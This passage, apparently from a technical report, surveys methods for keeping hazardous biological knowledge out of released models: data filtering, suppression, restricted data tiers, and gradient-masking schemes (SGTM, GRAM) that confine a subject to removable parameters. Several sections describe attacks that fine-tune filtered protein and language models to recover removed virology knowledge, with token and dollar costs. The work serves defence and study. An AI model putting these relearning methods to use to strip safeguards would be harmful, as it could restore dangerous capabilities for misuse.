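The savings may last through later upgrades to the same base. Nutter and colleagues trained one adapter on a 32-billion-parameter base and used it successfully at several later stages of post-training. In one of Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, the weight changes that restored a missing skill also worked on later checkpoints of the same run, without more training. They did not help a model trained from a different random start. *Heirloom* (2026), which concerns personalised models on phones, describes a similar limit. When the developer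 of a small model refreshed its base, copying users' old adapters to the new version lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points. A developer should therefore expect to repeat the restricted training for each new base.

### Cheap restoration helps outsiders too

Whatever makes a filtered base model easy to extend also helps anyone who can download the weights. If a few dozen pages of Rust close half the gap, an outsider doesn't need a large dataset. They also don't need to update the whole network. In chess, Marosi and Antal restored the missing skill by training one upper layer or a small LoRA adapter, though this took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as full training.

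The developer still has several advantages:

| What the developer has | How it helps | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The removed documents, already sorted and labelled | Covers the whole subject, with little junk | Collect and check a new set |
| The original general data | Supplies replay | Use public web text |
| The optimizer state and checkpoints from before the end of pretraining | Makes the restricted text go further | Very little, if the developer keeps them private |
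| A large computing cluster | Allows long runs and many trials | Rent a smaller one |

Good coverage of a subject may matter more than the amount of text. Marosi and Antal took a chess model whose training data contained no checks and trained it to answer checks from knights, which a player can't block. The probability it gave to legal replies to such checks rose from 57% to 90%, but in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%. An outsider with patchy data on a hazardous subject might likewise train a model that does well on some steps and fails on others, while the developer can train on everything the filter caught.

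Private checkpoints could give the developer a large advantage. Developers usually reduce the learning rate almost to zero at the end of pretraining, a phase called the cooldown. An outsider who downloads the finished weights has to raise the rate again and start with a fresh optimizer state. Kotha and Liang compared this with a single continuous run in which the target text arrives during the cooldown. The continuous run used the target text 2.8 times as efficiently for instructions, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. They urge developers to publish the weights and optimizer state from before the cooldown, since these are more useful for further training. Publishing them for a filtered open-weight model would give outsiders one of the few advantages they can't buy.

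Filtering a subject out protects against relearning better than removing it after training. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never learned to answer checks needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target as models that had learned the skill and then lost it, when both started from the same level.

A developer that keeps its weights closed doesn't face this tension, provided it screens customers' fine-tuning data. It can choose whichever base model is easiest to extend.

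### Making the subject slower to relearn

A developer can try to make the filtered subject harder to teach to the published model. Glarou and Jaggi do this in *DETER* by adding suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on removed medical documents, making the correct next token less likely. These reversed steps use only the most strongly medical quarter of the removed text. The two kinds of step have separate optimizer states, because sharing one did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

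The benefit of suppression grew with model size. To match an unfiltered model's loss, a suppressed model needed three times as much medical text as a filtered one at 113 million parameters, 13.5 times as much at 521 million, and 20 times as much at 1 billion. Even at 1 billion, that text came to only 0.01% of the model's pretraining. But matching the loss didn't fully restore medical knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, the largest suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than one protected by document filtering alone.

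Suppression could also make a specialist more expensive. Glarou and Jaggi tested attacks, not authorised branching, but a developer that branches from the suppressed weights would presumably face the same slower learning. With two profiles, a branch saves money only if it costs less than half a pretraining run. If it would normally cost a tenth of a run, a fivefold increase would cancel the saving. The actual increase may be much smaller, because the twentyfold difference applies to a very short stretch of training. Once the model has overcome the suppression, it might learn the rest of the subject at a normal pace.

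The developer could avoid the problem by branching before suppression begins. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression still worked when it started 60% of the way through pretraining. In a 521-million-parameter model, relearning the subject then took 16 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. This was slightly more than when suppression started at the beginning, but the late start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. A developer could pretrain one filtered model to the 60% point, copy it, and apply suppression only to the copy it plans to publish. The private copy could learn the restricted subject over the remaining 40% of pretraining. If a full run costs $500 million, the private copy would add about $200 million, compared with $50 million for a short branch and $500 million for a second run from scratch.

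## Protein and genome models fine-tuned on filtered sequences

Rust and chess are harmless stand-ins for a hazardous subject, but researchers have also used viral sequences. They removed these from the training data of biological sequence models, which train on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text, and then fine-tuned the finished models on them.

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string written with four letters. A sequence model learns to predict missing or upcoming letters in millions of natural sequences, which teaches it which changes survive natural selection. Researchers use these models to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein and to design new proteins.

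The same abilities could help someone design a more dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data. The best-known example is Evo 2, a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). They then published the weights, code and training data.

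The exclusion had the intended effect. Evo 2's scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked, and when testers prompted it to generate such proteins, the output was effectively random. But Brixi and colleagues warned that fine-tuning the model for a particular task might get around the exclusion. EvolutionaryScale also removed viral data before training the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

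Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and finds documented safeguards for only 3.2% of them. More than half of the models with documented safeguards are general language models from the large AI companies.

### Filtering viruses out of a protein model

The most thorough test of this kind of filtering is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from October 2026. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained their own versions of ESM-2. This is the protein model that other developers most often fine-tune, according to Epoch AI. The team used five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, with one token per amino acid. At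 each size, it compared an unfiltered model with models trained on filtered data:

| What the filter removed | Share of training sequences |
|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close non-viral relatives | 4.8% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the broadest filters.

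Filtering did more damage to larger models. Removing all viral proteins raised the loss on unseen viral proteins by 0.006 at the smallest model size and 0.173 at the largest. An increase of 0.173 means that the filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower than the unfiltered model did. On non-viral proteins, the difference was less than 1% at every size.

The largest filtered model was also worse at ranking mutations in viral proteins by their effect in laboratory experiments and at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds. Filtering did not clearly worsen the mutation rankings of models below 650 million parameters, probably because even the unfiltered ones ranked mutations poorly.

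The family Retroviridae accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss at the largest model size, and it was the only family whose mutation scores clearly fell. Several others barely changed. The filter reduced performance most where the unfiltered model had been best, and ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins in general. As with *Deep Ignorance*, filtering might have had a larger effect if the unfiltered model had been better.

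### How soon the filtered models caught up

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 435,000 viral proteins they had removed. Each run used 1.31 billion tokens, and both its tokens and its compute were 0.42% of the pretraining totals. The table shows when models trained with the broadest filter matched their unfiltered counterparts. The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

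| Parameters | Predicting viral proteins | Ranking viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | 0.04% or less | 0.04% or less |
| 150 million | 0.08–0.13% | 0.04% or less |
| 650 million | 0.29–0.33% | 0.04–0.08% |
| 3 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 0.08–0.13% |

The protein-prediction figures cover the group that took longest to catch up at 650 million parameters, which consists of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. At that size, predictions for most proteins from human-infecting families had caught up by the first test, although filtering had hurt predictions for those families most.

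The team ran the folding test only at the end of fine-tuning. Models that had trained without viral proteins matched or beat their unfiltered counterparts in 44 of 45 comparisons across model sizes and contact types.

Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining needed to catch up rose with model size, although they had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. The larger models improved more with each step, but they also started further behind, and the second effect was stronger. The rise is clear up to 650 million parameters. The range at 3 billion is too wide to show whether it continued, and the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, the share fell as model size increased.

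In a variant of the experiment, the team also left Retroviridae out of the fine-tuning data to test whether this family, which accounted for so much of the damage, was skewing the estimates of the compute needed for recovery. At every model size, the models recovered their ability on other viruses with about the same compute. This doesn't imply that they also recovered it on Retroviridae. When the team had filtered only some families out of the pretraining data, the damage stayed mostly within those families, so a model seems to learn each family largely from its own sequences.

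A model can match its twin's average score but trail it on individual sets of laboratory measurements, where a perfect ranking scores 1. After the full run, each model was more than 0.05 behind its twin on at most two of the 45 sets, but the worst shortfall was 0.136. In a more practical test, the team trained three of the largest models further on laboratory results, as a biologist might. The restored model finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on viral proteins it had not trained on, and within 0.005 on non-viral ones. The model that was still filtered finished 0.063 behind on the viral proteins.

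### A cheap specialist and a weak safeguard

At $4 per H100-hour, restoring the largest model cost between $47 and $79, while pretraining it at the same price and chip utilisation would cost about $19,000. The earlier formulas set the cost of a branch at a fraction b of the pretraining cost, using 0.1 as an illustration. Here b is about 0.004, and the specialist is close to its unfiltered twin on every measure the team used. A protein model of this kind also has no chatbot training to repeat, so the branch is ready to use once fine-tuning ends.

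The specialist loses a little general ability. At 650 million parameters, the loss on non-viral proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 by the time viral performance recovered. That is more than the increase caused by filtering, but far less than the gap on viral proteins that fine-tuning closed. The team fine-tuned on viral proteins alone, and mixing in some of the original non-viral data (replay) would probably have reduced the forgetting.

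The result is much worse for a developer that publishes a filtered model and relies on the filter for protection, since anyone with the data and some machine learning experience can make the same specialist for under $80. Other researchers have also restored filtered abilities in genome models by further training, including Wei, Siegel and Henderson in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Wei and colleagues add that Evo 2's predictions about viruses are still too weak and unreliable to misuse easily.

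Even harmless fine-tuning weakened the filter. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap in ranking viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of viral experiments. Harmless training weakened the filters in *Deep Ignorance* less.

Filtering one model also does little while similar unfiltered models are available. The original ESM-2 is open and has no viral filter, so for now virologists and attackers can use it instead of fine-tuning a filtered model to restore what it lost. The experiment is more informative about future models that are good enough at virology for their developers to want to restrict them.

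None of these tests measures the ability to cause harm. Predicting amino acids well is far short of designing a working virus, and Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model.

### Why language models may be harder to restore

The branch was so cheap partly because viral proteins are a tiny part of the corpus. At 0.88% of the sequences, they would have supplied roughly 2.8 billion of the tokens in an unfiltered model's pretraining. The largest filtered model caught up after 0.8 to 1.3 billion, which is 28% to 47% as many. Roughly, then,

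b ≈ f × r,

where f is the subject's share of pretraining and r is the amount of subject data the branch needs, as a fraction of what the unfiltered model trained on. At the upper end, 0.0088 × 0.47 ≈ 0.004.

By this measure, the protein models needed a substantial fraction of their twins' training on viruses to relearn the subject. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, less than 1% of the roughly 40 billion that the strong filter had removed. The comparison is loose because about half of the removed documents were harmless and the attack text was more concentrated. But some of the difference between the two studies may come from how much of the missing material was restored in each.

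If a language model needed the same fraction of an 8.4% share, a branch would cost 2% to 4% of the pretraining budget, not counting any replay. On a $500 million run, that is $12 million to $20 million.

Restoring a language model might take more than restoring a protein model. All proteins use the same small alphabet and obey the same chemistry, so a model that has learned from millions of other proteins already has much of what it needs for viral ones. Fine-tuning a protein model also uses the same task as the main test, predicting hidden amino acids. A language model fine-tuned on virology papers has to answer questions and plan work as well as predict text.

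The data is also much easier to get. Public databases hold most of the relevant sequences and record which organism each came from. The developer therefore doesn't need to train a classifier, but this also removes the main obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues expected an attacker to face. Because the data is so easy to get, Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing it out of their estimate, and they caution that this may not be reasonable for other kinds of model.

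Biological models are also small. Most of those in Epoch AI's survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and Epoch AI thinks the field is limited more by a lack of good data than by compute. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the compute needed to restore filtered capabilities rises with model size and could become a real obstacle for much larger models. At these sizes, though, it is almost no barrier, so protection depends on controlling the models or the data.

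### Where a specialist would get its data

For existing viral sequences, a developer can use the public databases. For more sensitive data produced in future, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose a system of restricted access. Their paper appeared in February, and two of its authors also worked on the protein study. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it:

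| Level | Examples of data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Host range and related properties of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion in viruses that infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
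| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with those properties enhanced | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved users bring their code to the data and can take out only checked results. Similar systems already exist in health research. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid users to export the raw weights of models trained there on highly hazardous material. A developer would therefore have to bring its filtered base model into the environment, train the specialist there, and probably let vetted users work with it there. This is easy for a protein model that needs 20 GPU-hours. Continued pretraining of a frontier language model would need a large secure cluster, and the developer might be reluctant to put its most valuable weights on someone else's computers.

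An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for both private companies and government-funded laboratories. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. Reviewers would have to respond by a deadline, and scientists could appeal their decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadline and right of appeal because committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to decide, and their decisions are hard to challenge. Their proposal would also lift the restrictions on a pathogen's data during a serious outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

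Jassi Pannu, one of the paper's lead authors, told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky and have to guess what to exclude (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). A common classification would help developers decide what to filter and help specialists find where to apply for the filtered data. The incompatible data-use agreements of different US agencies are another obstacle, and Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, recommends replacing them with a single tiered framework.

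The February proposal covers only newly created data. It wouldn't make the protein models in the October study harder to restore, because the sequences used to restore them are already public. It could be more effective for laboratory measurements of what viral mutations do, and for virus families that scientists have yet to sequence, since the models learned each family mostly from its own data. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, restricting the measurements will protect less, and the researchers say their levels would need revision.

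## Selective gradient masking: confining a subject to reserved parameters

Filtering and branching keep the public model from ever training on hazardous text. Gradient routing lets a developer train a single network on all the text and choose which parameters learn from the hazardous part. If the hazardous knowledge stays in a small, known group of parameters, the developer can delete those parameters from the public model and keep them in the specialist model.

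*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique, which Wybitul later built into his plan for expert modules. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes SGTM as confining knowledge to a removable part of a model's weights.

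### Choosing which parameters learn

After each batch of predictions, the training program works backwards through the network to calculate a gradient for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves the parameter a small step the other way:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient.

This rule doesn't tie a fact to a place. A paragraph about a virus changes nearly every parameter a little, so what the model learns from it spreads through the network. In its simplest form, gradient routing adds one factor:

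new value = old value − learning rate × mask × gradient.

The mask depends on both the parameter and the text. Its value is usually either 1, which leaves the update unchanged, or 0, which cancels it. For virology text, a developer could set the mask to 1 for a few chosen parameters and 0 for the rest. The model would still use the whole network to predict the text, but training on it would update only the chosen parameters.

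Cloud and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a network that compresses an image into 32 numbers and then rebuilds it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

Researchers routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of the internal activity of a language model with 303 million parameters. After training, that dimension was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they hadn't routed any of those words.

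Their test closest to a real hazard used a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on a collection of hazard-related biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text, then tried to restore the biology by training on two documents from the collection, which is a very mild attack. The loss on biology remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

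### The three rules

SGTM lets the error signal pass back through the network normally, then discards the unwanted updates in every layer. Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked the signal itself, which also altered the gradients of parameters they hadn't meant to affect. They also left some layers unmasked, so the routed text could still update those. SGTM also trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved parameters, so that deleting them does less damage.

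The SGTM team's largest model had 254 million parameters in 16 layers. Each layer had 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 4,096 MLP units, which process each token separately. Before training, the team reserved one head and 64 units in every layer for biology. Given the model's dimensions, these contain about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the total.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, repeated this setup and set out the rules for each training example:

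| Training text | Prediction uses | Training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network | Only the reserved parameters |
| A random 10% of the other text | The network with the reserved parameters set to zero | Only the other parameters |
| The remaining 90% of the other text | The whole network | All parameters |

The second rule applies to text that the developer is confident is harmless. The third covers everything the developer is less sure about, including any hazardous documents the classifier missed. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero to make the public model.

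After its reserved parameters are deleted, a model can have a misleadingly high loss on biology just because it gives biological words extremely low probabilities. The SGTM team therefore trained a small correction after deletion, with one adjustable number for each token in the vocabulary. This reverses such shallow forgetting, so the remaining loss is better evidence that the knowledge is gone.

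### Absorption

When a filter misses a hazardous document, the public model trains on it like any other. Under SGTM, a missed document falls under the third rule and can update every parameter, but in practice much of what the model learns from it goes into the reserved parameters. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption.

The researchers suggest that the labelled documents turn the reserved parameters into the part of the network that handles the subject. When the model then trains on an unlabelled document on the same subject, that part already predicts some of the text correctly. This leaves less error for the other parameters to correct, so they learn less from the document.

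Cloud and colleagues based the idea partly on an experiment with children's stories, in which they tried to remove what a model learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing followed by deletion removed more of the subject than filtering did with the same labels. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, estimates from the charts that loss rose by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering when half of the stories were labelled. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, roughly in proportion to how much text the researchers routed.

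Another method in the same experiment gave the tree stories their own sub-network, which was not used to predict any other text. It did much worse than filtering unless every tree story had a label. This fits the explanation, because unlabelled tree stories never passed through the sub-network trained on the labelled ones.

Nardo argues that training does not push a model to store dangerous knowledge twice if the model can always use the reserved copy, but adds that the reserved part must be large enough to hold that knowledge. A commenter on Nardo's post doubted this because they expected gradients passing back through the reserved parameters to teach earlier layers the same things. They put a 63% probability on the rest of the network still learning a significant amount.

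The SGTM team looked for absorption directly in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They gave the trained model new stories without masks and measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters, relative to the group's size. Spanish stories mostly affected the reserved parameters, and English stories mostly affected the others. Spanish stories also affected the reserved parameters much more strongly than English stories did.

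The evidence is weaker for the parameters that stay in the public model. Their updates from Spanish were only slightly smaller than their updates from English, which seems hard to reconcile with how little Spanish they learned. The team suspects the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The measurement also comes from a model that had already specialised, so it can't show how much Spanish reached these parameters early in training.

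### How much leaks when labels are missing

To measure the result of absorption, the team trained models on 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of Spanish translations. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, deleted the reserved parameters after training, and measured how well the rest of the model predicted Spanish. They then trained ordinary models on the English stories plus various amounts of Spanish, to find how much would give the same loss. Leakage is the ratio of the two amounts:

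leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run.

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million such tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000, so the leakage was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from the documents the filter misses. In a 64-million-parameter model, SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled.

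Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, even though the number of reserved heads and units stayed the same and so was a smaller share of the larger models. If the trend continued, SGTM would ease Rathi and Radford's worry about examples that slip past a filter, but frontier models are far larger than 64 million parameters.

With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed nearly as much Spanish as a perfect filter, and more than a filter that missed the same 1%. But the SGTM model's English was slightly worse, about as good as the imperfectly filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training. When the team varied the classifier's accuracy, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at almost every setting except perfect detection. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish.

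Spanish is an easy subject to isolate because almost every word marks a text as Spanish. The missed stories were also a random sample, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss documents with unusual wording or a misleading context. The reserved parameters might not respond to those documents either. Roland and colleagues later found a similar advantage with half of the labels missing from real scientific text, but they list non-random errors as an open question. They say that absorption is still an unproven explanation for their result.

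### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The team trained the 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article a main topic, and biology accounted for 3.7% of the tokens. The team didn't add labelling errors here because the labels were already imperfect. For example, an article on a disease counts as medicine but may contain a lot of biology.

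The team compared SGTM with two filters. The weak one removed the biology articles. The strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, where most of the remaining biology would be. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so they were trained on more of the remaining text.

The table gives each model's compute penalty, the percentage less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 99% means the unfiltered model would need only 1% of the compute, a compute ratio of 0.01. The team estimated the ratios from unfiltered models of four sizes, as Rathi and Radford did.

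| Subject | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter, though much less than the weak filter. The team reports the penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another. On a $500 million training run, 6% would be about $30 million, less than the $50 million for a branch in the earlier example. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they spent the same compute on more general text. A developer who chose SGTM over a filter would therefore give up more than 6%, at least when the restricted subject is this large.

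The pattern was similar when the team removed military history and warfare instead of biology.

### Teaching the biology back

The team then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. One had gone through RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text.

| Protection | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
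|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

By this test, SGTM was therefore as tamper-resistant as strict filtering, and an attacker needed seven times as much text to undo it as to undo RMU. The corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker needed two thirds as much biology text as the developer had. Relearning looked much easier in Marosi and Antal's Rust experiment, partly because they measured how soon a model closed half of the gap, and the second half takes longer.

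Some of SGTM's resistance comes from being a slightly worse model overall. To allow for this, the team repeated the attack on versions of the filtered models from earlier in training, when their general knowledge was no better than SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, and was more resistant than the strictly filtered one only for roughly the first 100 steps. At the start of the attack, its loss on biology also fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

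SGTM probably has the same weakness as filtering when a user supplies hazardous text in the prompt. The team expects this weakness and recommends SGTM as one safeguard among several.

### What the undeleted model knows

A developer could make a specialist from the same training run by keeping the reserved parameters. The SGTM team designed and tuned the method for removal, but also ran a small test of models with those parameters intact.

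The version that produced all the Wikipedia results above makes a very poor specialist. Before deletion, its compute penalty on biology was 85%, meaning it had learned only as much biology as an unfiltered model would with 15% of the compute. The penalty was this large because the first rule in the table let labelled biology update only 4.2 million parameters.

The team also tried a looser version. It reserved 256 MLP units per layer instead of 64, and it let biology text update two kinds of shared parameters, the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers and the weights that carry the MLP units' results back to the rest of the network. As compute ratios, where an unfiltered model scores 1, the biology results were:

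| Version | Before deletion (specialist) | After deletion (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest masking | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Looser masking | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Filtered model, for comparison | – | 0.05 |

Outside the restricted subject, the looser specialist was close to an unfiltered model, with a 3% penalty on the neighbouring sciences and a 1% gain on general knowledge. It meets the first half of capability parity but falls well short of an unfiltered model on the restricted subject. Its public counterpart also has more biology knowledge than a filtered model would. The relearning budget of 92 million tokens applies to the strictest version, and an attacker would probably need fewer tokens for the looser one because more biology has reached its shared parameters.

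SGTM trains the specialist on the restricted subject throughout pretraining, which in principle gives it an advantage over branching. But the looser specialist's ratio of 0.70 is no better than the 71% for chemistry learned late in DatologyAI's experiment. The two figures come from different subjects and methods, so they don't show which specialist would be better, but they suggest that masking can cancel much of the benefit of early exposure.

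A developer could train the undeleted model further on biology, updating all its parameters, and offer the result only to vetted users. This would require a separate branch and a second set of weights. Reserving more parameters might be cheaper. The team changed both the size of the reserved part and the strictness of the masks, so its comparison doesn't show which change helped the specialist more. Actual hazardous material would be a smaller share of the corpus than biology is of Wikipedia, so it might need fewer reserved parameters.

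Wybitul and colleagues also kept the reserved parameters in their models, but they did so to test whether unlearning does less damage when knowledge of biology overlaps less with other knowledge. They trained six models, using SGTM for between none and all of the training steps, and applied three unlearning methods to each. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much general knowledge as the ordinary model under two of the methods, including RMU. Under the third, the improvement was only 1.3-fold. A developer might therefore be able to use unlearning to remove biology knowledge that remains in the public copy after deletion, without much harm to its other knowledge. However, Wybitul and colleagues tested unlearning only on models that still had their reserved parameters, and did not report how much biology those models knew beforehand.

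SGTM achieved most of the separation even when it covered only the last 60% of training. It works less well when applied after pretraining, because the masks control where new knowledge goes and don't move existing knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds other steps to relocate that knowledge. In that paper, a finished model trained with the masking rule alone still scored 68.4% on WMDP's biology questions after deletion.

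All the results for the undeleted SGTM models are measurements of loss. The team considered its models too small for meaningful scores on WMDP, so it did not test whether the specialist could answer questions that the public version couldn't.

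## GRAM: several access levels from one pretraining run

SGTM isolated one subject at a time, and the strict version that removed biology best also made the weakest specialist. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that handles several subjects in one pretraining run and is meant to keep the model useful with or without its knowledge of each one. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio. Two members are from Anthropic, including Alex Cloud, who was first author of the paper that introduced gradient routing.

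### A core and one module per subject

GRAM keeps the ordinary MLP in each layer as a core that is always on, and adds a smaller MLP, called a module, for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the core and of whichever modules are on:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + ...

Here x is the layer's input, and m₁ is 1 if the first module is on and 0 if it is off. For a user cleared only for virology, the developer sets m to 1 for the virology module in every layer and to 0 for the others. Four subjects allow 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles.

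The modules resemble the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, but GRAM has no router choosing among them for each token. During training, the label on the text determines which module runs. After training, the developer decides this based on the user's clearance.

### One virology batch and one general batch

When a training batch consists of virology papers, the text passes through the core and the virology module in every layer, while the other modules stay off. The training program always updates the virology module. It updates the shared parameters, which include the core, the attention heads and the embeddings, only some of the time (with probability 0.5 in the main experiment).

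Anthropic's summary describes the strictest version, in which the shared parameters never learn from virology text. In the main experiment, the shared parameters learned from half of the virology batches. Training also sampled virology papers three times as often as they occurred in the corpus, so the shared parameters probably trained on most of the papers at least once, while a filtered model never trains on them. GRAM's public configuration lacks virology knowledge only to the extent that this knowledge was stored in the module instead of the shared parameters.

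When a batch is general text, the program runs the core and updates all the shared parameters. With a probability of 0.2, it also switches on one randomly chosen module and updates that too. With four modules, each is on for about 5% of the general batches. In the main experiment, each module therefore trained on roughly 0.8 billion tokens of general text, several times the amount of virology text that the virology module trained on.

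Both probabilities involve a trade-off, which Roland and colleagues measured on a small model trained on children's stories. The scores are compute ratios, so a score of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary model trained on all the data.

| Chance that restricted text updates the shared parameters | General text | Subject kept | Subject removed | Removed subject after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
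| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting restricted text update the shared parameters improves both the specialist and the general model, but leaves the public model with much more knowledge of the restricted subject.

The second probability controls how well the model works with modules on or off. At 0, the modules never run on general text, and switching one on lowered the general score from 0.98 to 0.87. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the score was about 0.93 with a module on or off. At 1, the core had always run with a module and scored only 0.79 without one. Roland and colleagues recommend 0.3 to 0.5 for the first probability and 0.2 to 0.5 for the second.

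### Switching story topics on and off

The stories came from SimpleStories, a collection of about two million short stories written by a language model and sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues treated four topics as restricted: deadlines, aliens, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Their model had 26 million parameters.

The GRAM paper compares its method with five separately filtered models, one trained on the 44 general topics alone and four that each added one restricted topic. It also tests two kinds of branch from a filtered base, one using LoRA adapters and one updating every weight in a separate copy. The last method, MaxEnt, is a form of post-hoc unlearning that trains a finished model to make its next-token predictions as uncertain as possible on the removed text.

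| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed topic after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Fully fine-tuned branches | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to filtering's on all four measures. The branches did worse on general stories, probably because every method except filtering was limited to the compute of one ordinary run. The restricted topics made up about a twelfth of the stories, so training the branches used a good part of that budget and left less for their shared base.

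The scores behind the averages differ widely between topics. In Roland and colleagues' figures, the GRAM model with all its modules off scored 0.61 on deadlines and 0.90 on bygone eras, while the filtered model scored 0.64 and 0.90. A model evidently learns from ordinary stories most of what it needs to predict a story set in the past, and no way of handling the restricted stories can prevent that.

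In one test, the models continued a story about a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. In GRAM's version, the boy met a small glowing alien when the aliens module was on and saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.
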